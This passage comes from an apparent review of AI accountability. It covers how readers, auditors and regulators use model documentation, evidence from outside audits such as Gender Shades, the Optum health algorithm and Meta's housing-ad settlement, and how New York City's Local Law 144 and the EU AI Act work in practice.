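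A regulator with the power to demand records can compare the card's warning with what the employer did. If the records show 4,000 automatic rejections, the employer will find it hard to claim it wasn't warned. However, the vendor can use the same warning to blame the employer, even if the vendor sells an automatic rejection feature, so the regulator should also check the product and its advertising. The regulator also needs the card for the version the employer used, but developers often track versions of their documentation haphazardly or not at all, according to *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025). If no law requires human review, the regulator may have no grounds to act.

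A campaigner can't demand the records, but can collect applicants' stories. If several people applied at midnight and were rejected within minutes, that would suggest nobody had read their applications. The campaigner can compare these stories with what the vendor wrote and take both to a journalist or the regulator. The company could dispute the evidence, but it would be hard to dispute the standard it was being held to, because the vendor wrote it.

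The rejected applicant can ask the employer whether a person reviewed the application, but only if the applicant knows that the employer used software and which product it was. The employer may not answer, and the contact address on the card belongs to the vendor. A notice from the employer and a way to appeal would be more useful to the applicant than a better card.

### Disagreement over who should certify

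With a label, readers don't have to interpret a document themselves, but they have to trust whoever awarded the label. Fischer and colleagues explored this with 16 people, most of whom developed AI or used it at work. They showed participants labels modelled on the European Union's energy labels. The study's labels graded two image-recognition models on accuracy, speed, energy use and robustness.

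Many participants liked the idea of a central, independent authority but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried about bias, and one thought an authority could be "bribed". Another recalled that people had cheated the organic food labelling system. Some preferred an open method that developers could apply themselves, because anyone could then check the result. One would rather test a model personally than rely on a label.

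An independent body could reconcile these preferences by awarding the label and publishing its method and data. This would not remove the risk of bribery, but it would make a false grade easier to expose. Readers could still misunderstand a label from an independent body. One participant thought a good robustness grade meant that a model seldom made things up, when it measured resistance to deliberately altered images.

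The sample was small and mostly male. The researchers had made the labels themselves, and five participants had worked with at least one member of the research team. The interviews are useful as a record of participants' reasons, but they can't show which kind of certification most people prefer.

### Auditors as readers

Auditors have the skills to interpret technical documents, so their difficulties are more likely to come from what companies withhold. Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, identified 438 people and 189 organisations whose work involved AI audits. They interviewed leaders in the field and received 152 survey responses, 56 of them from people who had taken part in an audit. Of these auditors, 43 answered a question about what they needed and could not get:

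| Unmet need | Share of auditors |
|---|---|
| A commitment from the company to address problems within a set time | 65% |
| Power to require changes before release | 53% |
| Reports of harm after release | 42% |
| The system's outputs or decisions | 40% |
| Permission to publish a report | 37% |
| The system's technical inputs | 35% |
| Access to the people who built or deployed the system | 23% |

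The most common unmet needs concerned what happened after the audit. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that the company did not make, which shows that auditors commonly lack the power to insist. The figure doesn't measure how often companies reject advice, because it counts auditors who were turned down once the same as those who were turned down by every client.

Auditors' access depended on their relationship with the company. No internal auditors reported lacking the data or technical access they needed, compared with 58% of contractors and 50% of auditors who had no contract with the company. Each group had at most 16 members, so the percentages are rough, but they fit Raji and colleagues' view that access is the main advantage of internal audits.

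Contractors had trouble publishing their work. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an audit firm, said clients would not hire her if she demanded disclosure. In the survey, 82% of respondents thought the law should require at least some disclosure of audit results, but of the 43 auditors who were asked for a link to their work, only four linked to any results. When respondents named the best auditors, they tended to choose people who published.

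Several interviewees had also seen companies avoid audits for fear of what the audits would reveal. Meredith Whittaker, a researcher, said that lawyers blocked internal audits to preserve "plausible deniability". These accounts lend some support to Winecoff and Bogen's suspicion that the same fear affects documents, although they concern only audits.

Nearly all respondents (95%) wanted the law to require audits, and this was their top priority. Their second was telling people when an automated system makes decisions about them. They disagreed about whether the law should define an audit. Some feared that a loose definition would let companies pass off superficial checks as audits, while others feared that a strict one would be too narrow. Formal accreditation of auditors was among the least popular proposals. It might exclude journalists and community groups, who have exposed harmful systems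 without accreditation.

Only 41% of the auditors called it critical to involve the people most at risk of harm, and only two provided documentation showing that they had done so. Confidentiality may explain some of the missing documentation.

### The tools auditors have

In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 audit practitioners at 24 organisations and catalogued 390 tools, counting checklists and model cards as tools. More than 180 helped people set or manage standards, and more than 110 measured a system's performance. About a dozen supported campaigns for change, and only two helped auditors communicate their results. The researchers found no public registry of audit reports. Auditors therefore have many tools for calculating measures such as impact ratios, but very few for getting anyone to act on the results.

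In an interview, a government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns in a dataset meant and how to draw useful measures from them. A datasheet could save much of that time. But auditors reported that companies often didn't record how they had sampled the data, which version of a model the documents described, or why they had made certain design choices.

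Some auditors distrusted access that companies controlled. One said that companies usually admit only "people who are willing to say nice things" about the technology. A journalist preferred to collect a system's outputs from outside the company, because the outputs are what affect people. The journalist described inside access as a possible trap.

Collecting data from outside a company has risks. In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were studying its advertising with data that users had donated. Auditors in the US also feared prosecution under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, if they broke a website's terms of service. One journalist said that starting even a single tool took an "insane" amount of legal work.

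Ojewale and colleagues recruited many participants through their own professional networks and searched for tools mainly in English. Raji worked on both this study and *Who Audits the Auditors?*, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected teams would be. But the participants had tried to hold companies to account and could report what had stopped them.

### What has changed since

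More recent work suggests that the same gaps remain. *Technical AI Governance in Practice* extended the catalogue to more than 400 tools and again found too few for discovering harm, communicating results or campaigning, though it also drew on interviews with 35 practitioners and is probably not independent evidence. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built one tool of the missing kind, WeAudit, which helps ordinary users compare the outputs of generative AI, discuss possible biases with each other and report them.

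Agreement on what an auditor does has been slow to develop. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of systems built from several AI components, found that over half the documents it examined did not specify a role for the auditor. More than 66% of the audits were only concepts or proposals. In aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete specified training.

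There is also disagreement about who will fill these roles. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes a field driven largely by traditional audit firms, standard-setting and investors. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that the European Union also needs audits by researchers and civil society, who are more likely to ask the questions that participants in Kawakami and colleagues' study wanted answered.

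Recent proposals respond to several of the auditors' complaints. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors disclose their financial ties, wait before moving between audit work and industry, and work under standard terms that stop companies shopping for a favourable auditor. Auditors would choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. The company's board and executives, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) puts more weight on the public, arguing that the law should give auditors access to proprietary information and suitable ways to communicate their findings widely.

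Redaction can protect trade secrets and keep dangerous details from attackers. But if the company decides what to remove, the campaigner and the rejected applicant will again be reading a document the company has edited.

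## What changed after outside audits of deployed systems

Auditors who can use a product themselves don't have to rely on a report the company has edited. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested the gender classification software that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold to app developers. A repeat of the test a year later is some of the best available evidence on whether an outside audit can change a product.

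### Gender Shades and the repeat test

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) introduced a new collection of test photographs because darker-skinned women made up only 4.4% and 7.4% of the people in two existing collections. Software could fail on most of these women and still score well overall. The new collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, contains official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had many women, and the mix of countries gave a wide range of skin types. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale, and the researchers classed the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker. About 270 of the members were darker-skinned women.

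The table shows the percentage of each group that the software misclassified in 2017, and the percentage of darker-skinned women it misclassified in August 2018.

| Company | Darker women, 2017 | Darker men, 2017 | Lighter women, 2017 | Lighter men, 2017 | Darker women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 4.1 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 17.0 |
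| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5 |

IBM's overall error rate in 2017 was about 12%, but its error rate was far higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru also checked whether lower-quality photographs from some African parliaments explained the results, by looking separately at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and included a wide range of skin types. The pattern remained, and all of Microsoft's errors on those portraits were on darker-skinned women.

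The researchers sent their paper to the three companies in December 2017 and named them publicly in February 2018. IBM released a new version of its software 66 days after receiving the paper, and Microsoft and Face++ did so after about six months. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) then ran the same test on the new versions and on software from Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not covered.

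All three original companies had improved, most of all on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's software went from about 56 errors on that group to about four, far too large a drop to be chance. IBM's software still misclassified one darker-skinned woman in six. IBM had reported an error rate of only 3.5% for this group from its own version of the test, which would have led a customer relying on that figure to think the problem was nearly solved. But IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident.

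This is stronger evidence than most research on audits provides. The researchers tested the same companies' products before and after Gender Shades was published, using the same photographs, which they had not shared with the companies. For comparison, they also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named. Those two companies' error rates in 2018 were similar to those of the named companies in 2017, so the industry as a whole had not solved the problem in the meantime. IBM and Microsoft also referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates.

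However, nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos with these photographs in 2017, so their software may also have improved, from a worse starting point. The researchers did not choose the two companies at random. They picked Amazon because it was promoting its software to the police, and Kairos partly because it had responded publicly to the original audit. Kairos therefore knew about the problem and still had a high error rate. This may mean that being named in the audit mattered more than knowing about the problem, or only that a small company needed more time. The companies named in the original audit could also have downloaded the same portraits from parliamentary websites and tuned their software to them. Buolamwini was also measuring the effect of her own audit, although others could check the results.

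*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) addressed some of these doubts by using photographs of 80 celebrities to test software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no public audit had yet covered. By October 2019, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups on the gender task was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai. Amazon had gone from one of the worst results to one of the best after being named in an audit. The size of its improvement is uncertain because the photographs were different, but Microsoft and Amazon are unlikely to have merely tuned their software to the parliamentary portraits.

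The improvement didn't extend to other tasks. When the software had to guess a person's age to within about eight years, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was about 29 points for both Microsoft and Amazon, but only 11 points for Clarifai. Guessing age is harder, and all three companies did badly at it. Raji and colleagues suggested that public audits may lead companies to fix only the tasks that auditors test.

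### Whether accuracy was the right aim

Gender Shades measured accuracy, and the companies responded by improving it. But software that guesses gender from a face can cause harm even when accurate. Raji and colleagues, including both researchers who conducted the original audit, pointed out that such software excludes people who are neither men nor women and can reinforce stereotypes. Face recognition, by contrast, identifies people, and if the police use it mainly to watch a minority, improving its accuracy for that minority may make the surveillance more effective.

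Efforts to improve accuracy can also cause harm. IBM assembled a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographs' licences permitted reuse, but neither the people who uploaded them nor the people in them had agreed to their use for face recognition.

Accuracy still matters, because a false match can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that many face recognition programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white faces. But an accuracy test can't settle whether the police should have the software, and Raji and colleagues warned lawmakers against treating a good result as a certificate that a product is safe to use.

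In June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equality in the US, IBM left the facial recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its software for at least a year, and Microsoft promised not to sell to the police until a federal law regulated the technology. Gender Shades probably contributed to these decisions, since campaigners and politicians had cited it for two years, but the timing suggests that the protests were the more immediate cause. In 2022 Microsoft announced that it would also withdraw the feature that predicted people's gender.

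### Racial bias in a health-care algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, took a more cooperative approach. They examined widely used software that helped US health systems choose patients for extra care, such as support from specialised nurses. The software gave each patient a risk score, and those above a certain score qualified automatically.

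A large hospital gave the researchers unusually good access to the scores, the data behind them and the later health records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients. This let them compare the health of patients with the same score. Among patients at the threshold for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to get extra care, the Black share of those enrolled automatically would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

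This happened because the developers trained the software to predict a patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for the patient's need for care. Health systems spent about $1,800 a year less on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had poorer access to care. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an audit that checked only the accuracy of those predictions would have found little wrong.

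Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the software's maker, which repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. The researchers and the company then tried a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Under the original version, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same risk scores. The new version reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

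That figure comes from an experiment on existing records. It doesn't show how many hospitals received a corrected version, or whether more Black patients got help as a result. The maker cooperated, but after publication New York's financial and health regulators still wrote to UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary Optum sold the software, and told it to stop using the software unless it could show there was no racial discrimination.

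### Skewed housing advertisements

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, and Meta's software selects which of those people see it. In 2019 Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues bought pairs of ads and showed that the software could skew an audience by gender and race even when the targeting was neutral. Later studies found similar results for job and education ads.

The US housing department filed a complaint about Facebook's housing ads in August 2018, after ProPublica reported that advertisers could exclude people by race. The complaint already covered ad delivery as well as targeting, so the 2019 study cannot have started the case, although it may have strengthened it.

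In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, to stop offering one targeting tool for housing ads, and to build a system that would reduce the skew. The penalty was the largest the law then allowed but tiny for a company of Meta's size, and the promise to change the software under court supervision was a much more serious consequence.

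The new system, called the Variance Reduction System, compares the people who could see an ad with those who do. It counts impressions, meaning each time an ad appears on somebody's screen. Suppose men and women in the eligible audience normally receive equal numbers of impressions, but a particular ad makes 40% of its impressions on men and 60% on women. The variance is half the sum of the two differences:

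variance = ½ × (|0.50 − 0.40| + |0.50 − 0.60|) = 0.10

The system corrects the skew by raising or lowering the advertiser's bid when Meta auctions the chance to show someone an ad. In January 2023 the Justice Department announced the targets, which covered most housing ads. By the end of that year, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for 91.7% of those ads by sex and for 81.0% by estimated race.

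Meta proposed and paid the outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. In one report, Guidehouse calculated that 81.3% of ads met the 10% limit for race, the same figure Meta had reported. The target was 80.1% for this wider group of ads, which included smaller campaigns. But Guidehouse had only Meta's totals for each ad, which it supplemented with artificial data, so it could catch an arithmetic mistake much more easily than a wrong count. The settlement let Guidehouse ask for more information, but only Meta or the government could take an unresolved dispute to court.

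In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested the system without Meta's help. They ran the same ads with and without it, for products likely to attract different audiences, such as hair care and golf. They switched the system on by labelling an ad as a housing ad. In all 18 comparisons by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. The researchers had to estimate Meta's baseline from the results of the ads with the system on, which makes those ads look closer to the target. Even so, ads that normally reached very different audiences reached similar ones with the system on, so it clearly had an effect.

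With the system on, ads also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and advertisers paid 12% more for each person reached. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less often. Making ad delivery fairer by showing everyone fewer opportunities does little to help someone looking for a flat.

Imana and colleagues traced part of the problem to the settlement. Because it counts impressions rather than people, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have no variance. The settlement also gives every ad the same weight. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for almost 79% of impressions, so Meta could meet the 81% target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers had no evidence that Meta did this, and housing ads may be distributed differently. They also showed that the loss of reach was avoidable,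 because splitting a budget equally among four groups defined by race and gender usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit ads, where the settlement's targets did not apply. When the researchers labelled the hair product ad as housing, 43–44% of the people who saw it were Black, compared with 55–60% when they labelled it as employment or credit and 60–65% with no label. The correction was much weaker where no court could enforce it. This comparison used only one ad and three audiences, so it needs repeating.

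The Justice Department's summary of the case, updated in January 2025, lists five reports by the reviewer, Guidehouse. In the latest of these, Guidehouse confirmed that Meta had met its targets from May to August 2024. Court supervision was due to end on June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended the agreement, it no longer requires Meta to keep the system. The Justice Department may also be less willing to bring a similar case because it concluded that month that federal guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional.

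### Audits that changed little, or whose effect nobody can trace

HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants, hired the audit firm ORCAA to examine some of its tools. It later announced changes, including that it would stop analyzing applicants' faces. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) noted in *AI auditing* that it did so only after a privacy group had filed a formal complaint with the Federal Trade Commission. Outsiders can't tell whether the company dropped facial analysis because of the audit, the complaint or bad publicity. HireVue also decided what the audit covered, and critics accused it of misrepresenting the results.

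Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic papers on AI auditing from 2018 to 2022, along with examples of audits by journalists, campaign groups, regulators, law firms and consultants. They found that AI audits, unlike audits in more mature industries, rarely led to consequences such as a product recall, a redesign or a new rule. Of the academic papers that tested a product, model or algorithm, only 14% mentioned accountability in their abstract, while about a third mentioned bias. Most presented findings but included no demand for a particular change.

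The word count is a crude measure because an audit can have consequences its authors never mentioned. Birhane and colleagues also acknowledged that effects are hard to detect and may take years to appear, and they did not calculate what share of audits led to change. Several of them had also worked on the catalogue of audit tools by Ojewale and colleagues, so the two studies' similar conclusions are not fully independent.

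Audits by journalists seem to have had the clearest effects. Their investigations led to lawsuits, new rules and the end of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. Campaign groups also won court cases. In Idaho, the American Civil Liberties Union obtained an order against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities. These auditors usually named a specific target and demanded a specific remedy. They also tended to work with the people the system had harmed, who had reason to keep up the pressure.

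### What the cases have in common

| Case | Publicity | Legal threat | Company's cooperation | Ease of repair | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender Shades | High, with companies named | Low at first | Not needed for the test | Fairly easy | Large drop in errors on the tested task |
| Health-care algorithm | High after publication | Came after the finding | Close work on a fix | Fairly easy, by changing what the software predicted | Bias fell by 84% in the maker's data |
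| Housing ads | High | Lawsuit and court supervision | Required by the settlement | Harder, with a cost to advertisers | Less skew, but fewer people reached |
| HireVue | Moderate | Complaint to a regulator | Company commissioned the audit | Easy to drop a feature | Facial analysis ended, for unclear reasons |

Every case involved publicity, so these cases can't show what happens without it. Publicity seems to have worked best when the repair also improved the product. The companies in Gender Shades reduced their overall error rate by 6 to 8 percentage points when they fixed the worst errors, an improvement they could advertise. The weaker correction for job and credit ads suggests that a company has much less reason to make a repair voluntarily when it raises customers' costs.

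Cooperation with the maker helped Obermeyer and colleagues find the cause and test a remedy on millions of records. Cooperation worked less well in HireVue's audit, where the company controlled the questions. The difference may be that the health researchers had their findings before they approached the maker and could publish them without its permission.

A legal threat produced the most durable obligation, but also the one that depended most on its wording. Meta met the targets in its settlement, but the settlement did not require ads to reach more people. It was left to the uninvited researchers to ask whether those targets measured the right thing.

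Four cases can't separate these influences, and researchers did not pick them at random. People are more likely to remember and write about audits that led to change. Suppose 10 of 100 audits change a product, and a reviewer hears of nine of those 10 but only nine of the other 90. Half the audits the reviewer knows about will have succeeded, although the true rate is 10%. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) runs this risk when it cites a review by Birhane and colleagues for the view that audits outside universities often result in significant sanctions, with a British regulator's fine on TikTok as an example. The review's examples from outside universities were mostly prominent organisations and cases, chosen to illustrate different kinds of auditing, so they can't show how often an ordinary audit succeeds.

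The bias can also run the other way, because a company may quietly fix a problem to avoid admitting it. To estimate how often problems are fixed after an audit, researchers would need to list audits before anyone knew the results, including evaluations of frontier models and audits required by law, and then re-test every system a year or two later.

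## Laws that require documents and audits

New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023, becoming the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The law seemed to offer researchers a set of audits that nobody had chosen because they were successful. Researchers have since counted the audits, read them and interviewed the people who carry them out, and state officials have reviewed the city's enforcement.

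### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that helps an employer assess applicants for a specific job or candidates for promotion. Before using such a tool, the employer must make sure that an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results online. It must give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which characteristics the tool assesses.

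*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), guidance from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, explains what an audit must contain. The auditor has to calculate impact ratios for both sexes, each category of race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but may not guess anyone's race or sex. The auditor normally uses records of real applicants, but if there are too few, may use test data, for which the department set no requirements.

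The law doesn't set a minimum for the ratios. If the hiring tool from earlier sections selected Black women at a third of the rate for white women, an employer could post that ratio and keep using the tool without violating this law, though it might be violating another law against discrimination.

The law places all these duties on the employer and none on the vendor, although the vendor usually built the tool and holds the data. The department does not approve auditors or collect their reports. It can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but job applicants cannot sue under the law.

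Employers also judge for themselves whether the law covers their hiring tool. It applies only if the tool's output is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other criterion, or is used to overrule conclusions from other evidence, including a person's judgement. An employer that gives the tool's score 60% of the weight and the recruiter's rating 40% therefore needs an audit, while one that uses the same tool but weighs the two equally doesn't. Applicants can't see the weights, and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's judgement about whether it applies.

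This definition was disputed before the law took effect. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 46 comments the city received in its last round of consultation. Campaign groups often wanted to remove the condition that a tool must substantially assist or replace human discretion, arguing that employers could use it to declare themselves exempt. Industry groups wanted to keep the condition, and the city did. Some of the researchers belonged to organisations that had commented, so they were not neutral, but later events supported the campaign groups' warning.

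### Why a missing audit proves little

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students searched for the required documents from 391 employers in October and November 2023. They spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, as a determined job seeker might. Through this search and a follow-up survey of employers, the researchers found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13. Only 11 had posted both.

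It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of these employers had broken the law, but Wright and colleagues listed seven reasons why a search might find nothing. The law's rules would treat these reasons very differently:

| Reason for finding nothing | Would the employer be breaking the law? |
|---|---|
| It uses no such tool | No |
| It uses a tool but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
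| It has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool | Only if it is wrong |
| It is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It has an audit but keeps the results private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
| It sends notices by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It posted the documents where few people would look | Possibly, since it has to post the summary conspicuously |

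All seven look the same from outside, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied, which Wright and colleagues called null compliance. The 18 audits could therefore represent a compliance rate of 90%, if only 20 of the employers used tools within the law's scope, or 6%, if 300 did.

The employers' own accounts are inconclusive. Of the 26 that replied to the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. That is an effect of the law, but it doesn't necessarily benefit applicants. The human reviewers who replace the software may be more biased, and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for the reviewers' decisions.

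The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, the level that US agencies have used as a warning sign, but auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, if not most, of the tools on the market have ratios below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to publish the audit. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups, but Wright and colleagues could not find out why.

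An employer may have a financial reason to hide a bad audit. The maximum penalty for one continuing violation would be $547,500 a year, and a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. A published ratio below 0.8 could become evidence in such a lawsuit, and the city has offered employers no protection from this. Fear of liability may keep companies from writing down problems, and here it may also keep them from publishing audits they already have.

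The sample came mainly from employers that recruit graduates of Cornell University, and the search took place only a few months after enforcement began. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send to applicants. Later counts found more audits, but nobody knows how many employers should have one, so this basic problem remained.

### What the published audits contain

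For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Some of the researchers are staff of the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination, but the team published its data and code so that others could check the work.

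At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits. This is compatible with the nine out of 386 in the earlier study, which counted ratios rather than audits. A full audit has 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for combinations. If each had an independent 3% chance of falling below 0.8, about half of all audits would have at least one ratio below that level. A low ratio for one small group is therefore weak evidence against a tool, but a reader who sees only "most ratios above 0.8" may overlook a serious problem for that group.

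Missing data made the ratios much less certain. In 83% of audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several audits those applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *a* people from a group applied, *s* of them got through, and *x* other applicants gave no information, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in this range:

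s / (a + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x)

The hiring tool selected 32 of 100 women and 40% of the men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.80. If another 50 applicants had not given their sex, the published ratio would still be 0.80. But if all 50 were women, the selection rate for women would be 32/150 if the tool rejected them all and 82/150 if it selected them all. With the men's rate unchanged, the impact ratio could therefore be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.37.

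When Gerchick and colleagues did this for the published audits, they found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that the unknown applicants probably did not all belong to one group. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was still 28%. Although these are only possible violations, they show why a ratio above 0.8 is not enough to clear a tool when the calculation leaves out many applicants.

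Some audits could not have revealed much about a tool. About 16% of reports used test data, and in some cases the auditor had generated applicants' scores at random. Random scores will favour no group on average, however biased the real tool is. Even audits of real applicants could be hard to interpret, because the law lets employers pool their data. An employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

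Following a tool over time was even harder. Of 25 reports from 2023, the researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13. For the other 12, the employer may have skipped the yearly audit, stopped using the tool or hidden the new report. Some employers posted the new report at the old one's web address, which erased the earlier results. The law requires the date the employer first used the tool, but 86% of audits omitted it.

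Companies still made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that no bias influenced its screening, but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor passed tools even when race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed one. Power thought that audits under these conditions would comfort people without revealing much.

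### Auditors between employers and vendors

The 16 practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed mostly supported the law's aim but did not think it worked well. One said the definition of a covered tool created "huge loopholes", and clients often began by asking whether they needed an audit. Another compared the law to a first pancake, which always turns out badly but makes the later ones better.

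The law placed no duty on vendors, so auditors had to persuade them to hand over data. Many vendors worried about revealing trade secrets or applicants' personal details. Cen and Alur pointed out that the law also left auditors to decide how to gain access to a tool, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) described similar trouble with data and metrics in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*. They work for Eticas, an auditing firm that built software to carry out the required tests. Such software can make the calculations easier, but it can't supply race or sex for applicants who left the question blank.

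The interviewees also disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some audited clients' tools and also advised on how to fix them. Others thought an auditor should only give a grade, and some of them called themselves assessors to avoid the conflict. Many had audited companies they already worked with. A few interviewees reported that some employers had another department of their own company do the audit, which goes against the city's guidance. By comparison, US law bans financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

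The audits did have some benefits inside companies. One auditor said that clients came away with a single document describing their AI system, and that staff learned to discuss responsible AI. Several others used the law to persuade companies to manage their data better. Winecoff and Bogen thought documentation might improve development practice in this way. However, the interviewees were selling these services and had reason to think well of them. *Auditing Work* and *Null Compliance* are also companion studies, so they aren't fully independent.

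### Enforcement by complaint

The department mainly waited for complaints. But an applicant who doesn't know that an employer used software won't know to complain, so the employers who disclosed least were the least likely to attract complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% never reached the department. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

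According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. All had published an audit, so the department was checking employers that had at least tried to comply. The department had particular trouble when an employer disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

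The department answered that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it had not looked where such evidence would be. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of technical experts. It declined to find out why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate fully the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which conducts these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but their account matches DLA Piper's.

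Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department could do so but rarely did, and the department blamed a lack of resources. That excuse has become weaker. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a November alert to the law firm's clients, described a larger budget, more staff, a new data analysis division and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. It advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. But Levine's early priorities also include pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights, so employers don't yet know how much attention the hiring law will get.

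The Comptroller's review resembled the re-checks in the Gujarat pollution trial, but it happened once and tested the department more than the auditors. Still, it made a public body explain itself and promise changes, which the 116 audits had not done.

### What European laws add

The European Union's AI Act would treat the hiring tool as high-risk and place most of the duties on its vendor. The vendor would have to prepare technical documentation covering the tool's design, training data, tests and known limits, keep it for ten years and give it to national authorities on request. An authority could order the vendor to correct the tool or withdraw it from the market. Fines for breaching these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An employer could not avoid the Act by giving the score a little less weight, although the Act exempts some tools that do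 only narrow or preparatory tasks.

The Act is weaker than Local Law 144 in one respect, because it normally lets a vendor of hiring software check its own compliance instead of requiring an independent auditor. The public also won't see most of the documentation. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

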